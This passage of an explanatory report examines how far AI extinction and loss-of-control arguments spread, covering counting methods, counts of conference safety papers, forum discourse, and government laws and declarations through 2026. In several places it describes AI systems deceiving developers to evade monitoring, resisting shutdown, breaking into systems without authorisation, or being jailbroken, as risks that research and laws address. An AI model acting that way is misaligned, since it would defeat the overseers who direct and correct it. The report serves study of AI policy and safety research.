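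Both methods produce false hits, which the researcher has to remove. For example, doctors may write of an existential risk to a patient, and a trade union may call AI an existential threat to its members' work. The researcher then divides the remaining hits by the number of AI documents from the same year to get a rate.

The last step is to check a sample by hand. This yields two numbers. Precision is the share of hits that are genuine, and recall is the share of all genuine mentions that the search found. Together they correct the raw count:

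$$\text{genuine mentions}\approx \text{hits}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is easy to estimate because it only requires reading some of the hits, though a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If 33 of 50 hits are genuine, precision is 66%, give or take 13 percentage points. Recall takes more work to estimate, because someone has to read texts that the search rejected, and nearly all of them contain nothing relevant.

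Rare subjects need particular care because even a classifier that is right about most papers can overcount them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 papers discuss extinction, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It classifies about 99% of the papers correctly, but it flags 199 as discussing extinction, and about half of those are mistakes.

### An invented example

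In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a researcher collects every document about AI that a government published in 2022 and 2023 and searches them for the word "existential".

| Invented figures | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI | 500 | 2,000 |
| Documents containing "existential" | 10 | 60 |
| Rate before checking | 2% | 3% |
| Hits about jobs or creative industries | 0 | 20 |
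| Genuine mentions | 10 | 40 |
| Rate after checking | 2% | 2% |

The count rises sixfold, but the number of documents rises fourfold, so the rate only goes from 2% to 3%. The researcher reads the 60 hits from 2023 and finds that 20 are about a threat to jobs or creative industries. Without those, the rate is still 2%.

The ten hits from 2022 need the same check. If four of them had also been about jobs, the true rate would have risen from 1.2% to 2%, and the conclusion would reverse. The counts are also so small that chance could explain even the unchecked rise of one percentage point, which has a standard error of 0.7 points if the documents are treated as a random sample of what officials might have written.

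Even with a flat rate, four times as many documents now mention extinction, so an official who reads a lot of them is more likely to come across the argument. The count therefore helps show how many people may have heard the argument, while the rate helps show how prominent it is in discussion of AI.

### News coverage as a baseline

News coverage gives a sense of how much attention to AI grew. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and found that coverage of AI rose tenfold between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. A tenfold rise in news stories about AI extinction over the same period would not be evidence of greater emphasis on extinction, because its share of AI coverage would be unchanged.

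The work of Ryazanov and colleagues also shows how much cleaning a corpus can need. Their searches returned 15,539 articles, from which they removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 that did not mention AI in the text itself. That left 6,055 articles, or 39% of the total.

They then looked only at the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A program labelled each one with semantic frames, which are standard descriptions of a situation and the roles in it. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images contains the frame "Warning", with artists as the speaker. Ryazanov and colleagues compared how often each frame occurred before and after the release. They found that journalists had come to associate AI more closely with dangers and risks, and that experts and political leaders had become more central to the coverage.

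The emphasis changed as well as the volume. The extinction statement can't have contributed much to this, because the data end on 31 May 2023, the day after it appeared, but the pause letter might have. Danger is also a much wider category than extinction, and Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim about ChatGPT. They found the articles through Google, which they note may favour recent ones. This would exaggerate the rise, although they doubt that it seriously affects the results.

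*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* combines a database of worldwide news with Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. News coverage of AI tended to rise with new capabilities, and regulation tended to increase with coverage. The analysis raises the possibility that any coverage, alarming or not, leads to more regulation. But new capabilities could also prompt journalists and regulators to act independently, in which case the coverage would have had little effect on regulation.

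### Safety papers at the main conferences

The best count of research texts is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published on LessWrong. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the venues in the ESPAI sample. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

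| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (partial) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 15.5, the conferences by 2.5, and safety papers' share of the total by 6.3. Unlike in the invented example, most of the increase remains after dividing by the size of the field.

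Classifier errors are unlikely to explain the trend. If the model wrongly flagged a constant proportion of papers, that proportion could be no higher than 0.3%, the entire safety share in 2019. Errors could have become more frequent, because many recent papers use words like "alignment" and "safety" in their abstracts whatever their subject, but they would have to account for several hundred papers a year to remove the trend.

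The largest relative jump came in 2024. Researchers submit papers to these conferences about six months in advance, so many of the 2023 papers came from work that began before ChatGPT's release. The 2024 conferences were the first for which researchers could have planned nearly all the papers after the release.

Whether these papers reflect AI-risk arguments is harder to establish. The largest group, with 657 papers, is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The next largest groups are on training models to behave as intended (457) and making them robust against deliberate attacks (298). A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and withstand attacks, and would pay for this research even if nobody worried about extinction.

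Far fewer papers covered the subjects closest to the argument. Over all eight years there were 55 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, which means keeping a system safe even if it has the wrong goals. These make up 4% of the safety papers and less than 0.2% of all papers the conferences accepted. However, their number grew from almost nothing, and the counts leave out much safety work that appears as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts instead. The LessWrong analysis does not score each paper's relevance to existential risk, because language models gave poor ratings of it. The analysis therefore shows a large rise in safety research, an unknown part of which reflects uptake of AI-risk arguments.

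It also has evidence on who writes the papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16%) had one. The search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from researchers outside the community where the arguments arose. That could be because the arguments spread, or because AI safety became an ordinary branch of engineering that people enter for ordinary reasons.

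### Why another count finds no change

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts a much broader set of articles and gets a different result. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, with the yearly number growing by 315%. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312%. In both reports, safety made up about 2% of all AI research because the rest of the field was growing quickly too.

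This need not contradict the conference figures. ETO covers all AI research, including a great deal of applied work, and its definition of safety includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which the conference count puts in a separate class. A rise in papers about deceptive AI could be too small to noticeably change ETO's share. Rounding could also hide growth, since a share that rose from 1.6% to 2.4% would be "about 2%" at both ends. The first total stops in 2022 and the second in 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

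*How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because no accepted one exists. AI safety has no standard journal and no single category in the main research archives. ETO trained a model to recognise articles that fit its definition, and warns that the model produces false positives and that the totals are estimates.

Joining the editions into a longer series is also unsafe. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. A newer edition, ETO's *AI safety*, gives an American total of 11,829 for 2019–2024. The total should have risen, because the newer edition replaces 2018 with 2024 and shows American output growing by 66% over the period. The lower figure probably reflects a change in the classifier, the underlying collection or the handling of articles whose authors have no known country, rather than a real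 decline in American safety research.

### Papers that use the words themselves

None of these figures is a direct count of existential-risk language. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, comes closest. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for works containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They got 3,437 results.

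Their way of removing false hits is more thorough than most. They assumed that two works which cite the same sources are probably about the same subject. The strength of the link between works *i* and *j* is

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{r\,\in\,R_i\cap R_j}\frac{1}{c_r}$$

where the sum runs over the references *r* that both works cite, and $c_r$ is the number of times the whole collection cites that reference. Dividing by $c_r$ stops a few famous books from linking everything to everything. A program then grouped strongly linked works into clusters. Jehn and colleagues dropped works with little or no connection to the rest, read titles and abstracts from each cluster, and voted on whether it was relevant. They threw out eight clusters in this way, including uses of "existential risk" in connection with illness, and later excluded three small ones that contained few relevant works. Ten remained, and one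 of them is about AI.

The number of works per year rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, growing by about 23% a year on average. The field was thus expanding long before ChatGPT. Output dipped in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased and those on most other subjects fell or stayed flat. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have switched to COVID-19. If so, the count reflects what researchers have time for as well as what they believe.

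The count has three weaknesses as a measure of uptake. It covers all global catastrophes, including climate change and engineered pandemics, so only part of the growth concerns AI. It also has no denominator, so it can't show whether work on existential risk grew faster than work on other subjects. Finally, a small group of authors wrote many of the works, so some of the growth may be the same people publishing more. Counting new authors each year would be a better test of whether the arguments had spread beyond that group.

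No study seems to have measured the percentage of AI papers each year that mention human extinction or loss of control. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) covers a related subject, but it is a narrative review of the hidden assumptions behind AI-risk arguments. OpenAlex would supply most of the material for a count, and clustering papers by shared references would filter out many of the false hits.

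### How the forum's own discussion shifted

One group of researchers analysed 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. Much of the AI-risk argument developed on LessWrong, so counting posts there can show how the community that makes the argument reacted to ChatGPT, but not whether the argument reached new people.

The researchers first read the posts and found two ways of writing about risk. The abstract kind is philosophical and concerns future systems that act on their own, as in the argument from instrumental convergence. The tangible kind stays close to what existing models can do and is mostly about people misusing them, for instance to write malware. To measure how common each kind was, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each. They used a language model to turn the posts and sentences into lists of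 numbers that represent their meaning, then put each post in the category whose examples it resembled more.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. Abstract posts made up the rest and remained the majority. A smaller shift in the same direction followed GPT-4's release, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts that the program had classified most confidently. Most authors wrote both kinds of post, so the change does not appear to come from one group of authors replacing another.

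How much can one trust the classifier? Three people coded a sample of 40 posts by hand and then agreed on the right answers, and the program matched them 85% of the time. (Any two of the human coders agreed on about 80%.) If it makes mistakes at the same rate in both directions and is right with probability *a*, the true share *p* follows from the observed share:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

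With *a* = 0.85, the tangible share rose from about 19% to 35%. Random errors would therefore have made the shift look smaller than it was, and they can't have created it.

One of the example sentences for tangible risk was about jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safety rules). No post could have closely resembled that sentence before ChatGPT existed, so some of the measured shift may reflect the new product name rather than a change in what worried people. Rerunning the analysis without product names would show whether it does.

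Even if the result is accurate, it describes only proportions within a discussion of AI risk. The number of posts about extinction could still have risen after ChatGPT, as long as posts about misuse increased faster.

### Laws, strategies and other policy documents

*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study for the European Union. It combined automatic text analysis with close reading to track how policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the EU's AI Act. The prominent themes were cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences of risks at scale.

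Extinction is not among those themes. This is decent evidence that it was not central to the EU discussion, but weak evidence about whether mentions increased. An argument could go from appearing in one document in a thousand to one in fifty, a twentyfold rise, without becoming a main theme.

The largest collection of policy texts is AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 AGORA documents cover each category in a list of AI risks. Security vulnerabilities had the best coverage, followed by governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered categories included AI welfare, risks from many interacting AIs, and concentration of power. The category closest to AI-risk arguments, AI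 that pursues its own goals against human ones, was in neither group, so it ranked somewhere in the middle.

The high position of "governance failure" is probably an artefact. An earlier page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers to disregard it because the model did not identify the category reliably enough. The model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document contains the language of governance, which is common throughout an archive of governance documents. The same weakness could inflate other categories to a lesser degree.

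Human checks of the model's ratings are still limited. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026, describes a fuller validation as under way. Most of the documents in the archive are American, and many are proposals in Congress, which are far easier to introduce than to pass into law. The published results are a snapshot, so they do not show whether coverage of any risk grew after 2022. However, the documents are dated, so sorting the ratings by year would give a first estimate of the trend.

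The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* draws the clearest distinction between mentioning a risk and acting on it. It scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk: 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention without any measures, 2 for specific measures, and 3 for specific measures with enforcement. Long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67 and the related category of alignment and control averaged 1.04, so on average the documents did little more than mention these risks. Monitoring for deceptive alignment scored close to zero across all 21.

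Existential risk still scored higher than economic risks, which averaged 0.30. If governments took only familiar harms seriously, one would expect the opposite, but the sample may explain the result. The author chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included the safety policies of AI companies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. A sample of legislation alone would probably score lower. The scores also depend on one person's judgement, although the author has published the reasoning and excerpts behind them.

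### Parliament and Congress

Counting mentions of AI in Hansard, Britain's parliamentary record, can easily mislead, even though the record is complete, public and dated. For the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar started with 1,025 speeches from 2015 to July 2022 that mentioned AI. More than 250 were from 2018, when the government debated a report by a House of Lords committee on AI. Many other speakers that year used AI as little more than a catchphrase.

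The original collection ended before ChatGPT's release, so Pretnar Žagar added 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024. A program grouped the sentences that mention AI by subject, and a new group about risks appeared in the later period. She connects this group with the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The two sets of speeches have different selection rules. The older set contains any speech that mentions AI, even in passing. The newer set contains only speeches from debates with AI in the title, where speakers are likely to discuss its risks. The selection may therefore account for part of the change in subject. The analysis also did not count references to extinction, so it provides little evidence about AI-risk arguments in particular.

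By 2026, a word search of Hansard would also count speeches supported by the same organisation as independent evidence of uptake. On 8 January, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the extinction statement and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI and also thanked ControlAI (Hansard, 2026). Counting distinct speakers and marking quotations separately would reduce this problem but not remove it.

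lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed a ControlAI statement mentioning extinction risk by May 2026. The assessment discloses its authors' ties to the campaign. Signing shows public support for a text that someone else wrote, but not how often the signatories raise the subject themselves, so signature counts can't replace counts of existential-risk language.

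One forum author used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements about AI by every member of the U.S. Congress. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members.

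People can take AGI seriously without accepting AI-risk arguments. About a third of the members on the author's list worried mainly or only that China would win the race. Senator Pete Ricketts, for example, spoke of AGI as a possible finish line. Closer to a dozen members showed concern about AI safety, and some of them were thinking mostly of misuse or job losses.

The author warns that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, and that the models' scores are noisy. Spot checks found the scores reasonable and the quotations mostly accurate, with at least one small mistake. The survey supports the modest conclusion that few members of Congress had spoken publicly about AGI as a serious prospect. It has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether that number had grown since 2022.

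*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, who came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach examines how the witnesses shaped the senators' understanding of AI, and argues that participants presented some forms of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American.

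Leach's findings suggest that a word count of hearings would partly measure who was invited to testify. If a committee invites people who build advanced AI, the record will contain their concerns, whether or not the senators share them. Counting the senators' questions separately from the witnesses' testimony would help. The topics also vary, and two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are unlikely to prompt much talk of extinction. Leach chose the hearings for close reading and had no comparable set from before ChatGPT, so they don't show a trend.

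No good count of existential-risk language seems to exist for Hansard, the Congressional Record or United Nations debates. All three are public, and a researcher could search each for the same terms in records from before and after November 2022. The hard part would be reading enough of the results to distinguish speakers who fear extinction from those who are quoting someone else or dismissing the idea.

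## What key government texts say about extinction and loss of control

Close reading can answer questions that a word count can't, but only for a small number of texts. This section covers prominent texts from Britain, the European Union, the United States and international meetings. Because they are hand-picked, they can't show how common language about extinction and loss of control was, but they do show what governments published or signed.

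Three questions apply to each text: whether it mentions extinction or loss of control, whether the government endorses the concern or only reports it, and whether anyone must act as a result.

The House of Lords Library, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because it works too fast or they trust it too much. It is active when the AI system itself undermines their control. AI-risk arguments are mostly about the active kind, but many government texts could mean either.

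| Date | Text | Extinction or loss of control? | Endorsed or reported? | Duty, and status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's AI Act proposal | Neither, only human oversight | – | Stop mechanism for high-risk systems; became the AI Act |
| September 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | Long-term risk from AI with the wrong goals | Endorsed | None for companies |
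| March 2023 | UK white paper on AI regulation | Existential risk | Acknowledged as improbable | None |
| September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen's speech | Extinction | Reported, with a call for action | None |
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Loss of control | Endorsed | Companies had to report safety tests; revoked January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Loss of control | Endorsed | None |
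| 2024 | EU AI Act | Loss of control | Reported | Companies must assess and reduce risks; in force |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Neither | – | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Loss of control | Endorsed | Detailed commitments for companies that sign; in use |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Loss of control | Reported | Safety plans and incident reports; in force |
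| September 2026 | White House accord | Models acting in unintended ways | Endorsed | Voluntary controls and audits |
| September–November 2026 | US–China dialogue | Human control of AI | Endorsed | No published duty |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | Both | Endorsed by its sponsors | Ban on superintelligence; not passed |

Governments said more about extinction and loss of control in 2023, less in several places in 2025, and more again in 2026, mostly in the United States. The most specific binding duties, however, came in 2024 and 2025, when governments were saying less about these risks in summit statements.

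### Before ChatGPT

The British government had taken up the argument more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In its 2021 strategy, it wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This means the risk from AI with unintended goals, which is the core of the AI-risk argument. Officials were to assess long-term risks and work with researchers on preventing catastrophes, but the strategy placed no new obligations on companies.

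The European Commission's proposal, published five months earlier, dealt with AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, where a bad decision can harm an individual. It did not discuss machines escaping human control, but it would have required developers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer could interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The Commission proposed this rule for ordinary product safety reasons, though someone who feared an AI takeover would want it too. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

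### The statements of 2023

Britain's white paper of March 2023 came out after ChatGPT and GPT-4 but expressed less concern about existential risk than the 2021 strategy. It cited existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. The government proposed no new law for AI itself and planned for existing regulators to apply a set of principles. Guidance for those regulators, published in February 2024, took a stronger position on control. According to the House of Lords Library, it said that being able to intervene in a system and interrupt it was vital, however safe or autonomous the system was.

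The tone had changed by the autumn of 2023. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament. She presented it as the view of experts rather than as her own, but she then called for a global panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, which strongly suggests she thought the warning deserved a response.

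President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", but it did more than any of the year's other texts. It defined a class of powerful models by dangerous capabilities they might have, including evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". This is active loss of control and close to deceptive alignment. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. Because the amount of computing triggered the duty, officials did not first have to decide whether a model was likely to deceive anyone.

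Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories, including China and the United States, warned of catastrophic harm and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said it was especially urgent to understand the risks better and act to address them, but they described this action only in general terms, and the declaration contained no rules for companies.

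Britain followed it by committing staff and money. The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit and set up a Central AI Risk Function that autumn to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control.

### Quieter statements and firmer rules, 2024–2025

Soon afterwards, a recital in the EU's final AI Act repeated the Bletchley phrase about control and human intent almost exactly, and added the risk that models could copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not binding on their own. This one also attributes the concern to "international approaches", so the EU reports it without fully endorsing it.

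The articles that follow do bind companies. Anyone who provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies that broke them.

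The EU's code of practice of July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act.

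California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the clearest American example. The law counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a route to catastrophe, which it defines as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan for handling such risks and report critical incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In its findings, however, the legislature wrote only that "there is concern" about loss of control and did not say that it shared that concern.

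Several governments moved away from the language of 2023. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks later, the Paris summit produced its statement on inclusivity and sustainability, which neither Britain nor the United States signed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that innovators would no longer be limited by standards that had served as a cover for censorship and regulation.

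The American retreat ended a reporting duty for companies as well as changing the vocabulary. But Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research on understanding AI systems and keeping them under control.

It is harder to show that Britain retreated from its concern about severe risks. It objected to the Paris statement partly because the statement did not deal adequately with national security, and its renamed institute continued to work on control. In October 2025, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he stressed that he was not forecasting a film plot. The government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond if people lost control of an AI system.

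The bigger change in Britain was that the government scaled back its plans for AI legislation. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and again in the King's Speech. In March 2025 a minister was still refining the proposals. By June the government had put off a short bill in favour of a broader one in the next session, according to a Guardian report cited by the House of Lords Library. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas instead of "a big all-encompassing bill". No bill had appeared by January 2026.

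### Why mention and duty part ways

Extinction is hard to write into an enforceable law. A regulator can fine a company for failing to file a report, but cannot easily prove that the company raised the chance of human extinction from 1% to 2%. Drafters therefore use criteria they can check, such as the amount of computing, a number of deaths or whether a model resisted shutdown. These criteria can address concerns about extinction without mentioning it.

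Leaving the word "extinction" out of a law also makes it easier to find support. A legislator who thinks that talk of extinction is science fiction may still want companies to report a model that breaks into a hospital's computers. The same report would be useful to legislators who take extinction seriously, so a legislator who votes for the law could hold either view.

Countries that disagree about regulation can sign the same declaration warning of a risk because it requires little of them, and adding duties would drive some of them away. A government can therefore sign a strongly worded declaration without planning to act on it. The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest case, although its phrase about control later helped to explain a binding law that many of its signatories would never have accepted for themselves.

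### The return in 2026

According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", in contrast to Bletchley's focus on safety. In March of that year, the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) summarises its priorities as child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education.

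Senator Bernie Sanders's bill from the same month, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), opens very differently. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned about "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. That finding only reports other people's warnings, but the bill proposes a drastic remedy, which is to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws against the dangers of AI.

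An executive order issued in early June covered the sharing of advanced models with the government before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies the order as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. The order restored some of the flow of information from companies that Biden's order had made mandatory.

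The White House accord of 29 September went further in substance. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed that each company should monitor the "alignment of its models" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*) and make sure the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the arrangement. The accord does not mention extinction, but an AI that breaks into systems without being told to is a concrete case of loss of control.

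The accord is voluntary, however. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of quite different strictness. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

The accord's title, which refers to "Super Intelligence", also misleads anyone tracking existential-risk language. In AI-risk arguments, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Trump uses the term for AI in general because, as he told the United Nations in September, he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In the same speech, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." According to Business Standard, an order of 29 September told US agencies to adopt the same usage where the law allows it, and to propose a federal definition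 within 60 days. A search for "superintelligence" in American documents would therefore show a surge unrelated to fear of extinction.

Talks with China produced similar language about control, but even less in writing. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would also share ways of testing models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

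In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.

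Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human being, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement mainly addresses passive loss of control, in which commanders leave a decision to a machine, and barely addresses a machine that resists them. It is also difficult to assess, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The White House's written account of Biden and Xi's meeting in November 2024 did include a narrower understanding, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

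### The superintelligence bill

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only text in the table that both names the destruction of humanity as a danger and proposes a legal duty to prevent it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models.

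The definition of superintelligence determines how much the bill would forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also included systems able to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The press release for the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold for ability, requiring the AI to exceed human abilities across most domains.

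The law firm Crowell & Moring describes more concrete criteria in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), including speeding up AI research, getting into protected systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Some of these could apply to systems far short of what most people would call superintelligence, depending on whether the bill requires several of them together. A broad definition would make the ban harder to evade but also harder to pass, and it might extend a ban meant for future systems to some current ones.

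Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced the bill. But its two sponsors do not speak for the US government, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

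### State laws and the November elections

California's law had been in force since January when JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen told Common Dreams in September that the only protections the United States had in place were "completely voluntary". That was a fair description only of federal rules for advanced AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

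Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January, in the November 2026 midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Members of both parties also launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

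Several proposals now before Congress would create duties related to loss of control:

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that California did not create in SB 53. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI with little human involvement.
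- Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. It resembles the European stop button of 2021, except that the homeland security secretary could also order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have developers promptly report any loss of control over autonomous agents.

None of these bills had become law by 4 December, when the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state laws. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

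Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Based on the November numbers, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's statements leave it unclear what he would sign. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he and Xi both want regulations.

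## Prominent scientists who changed their minds in public

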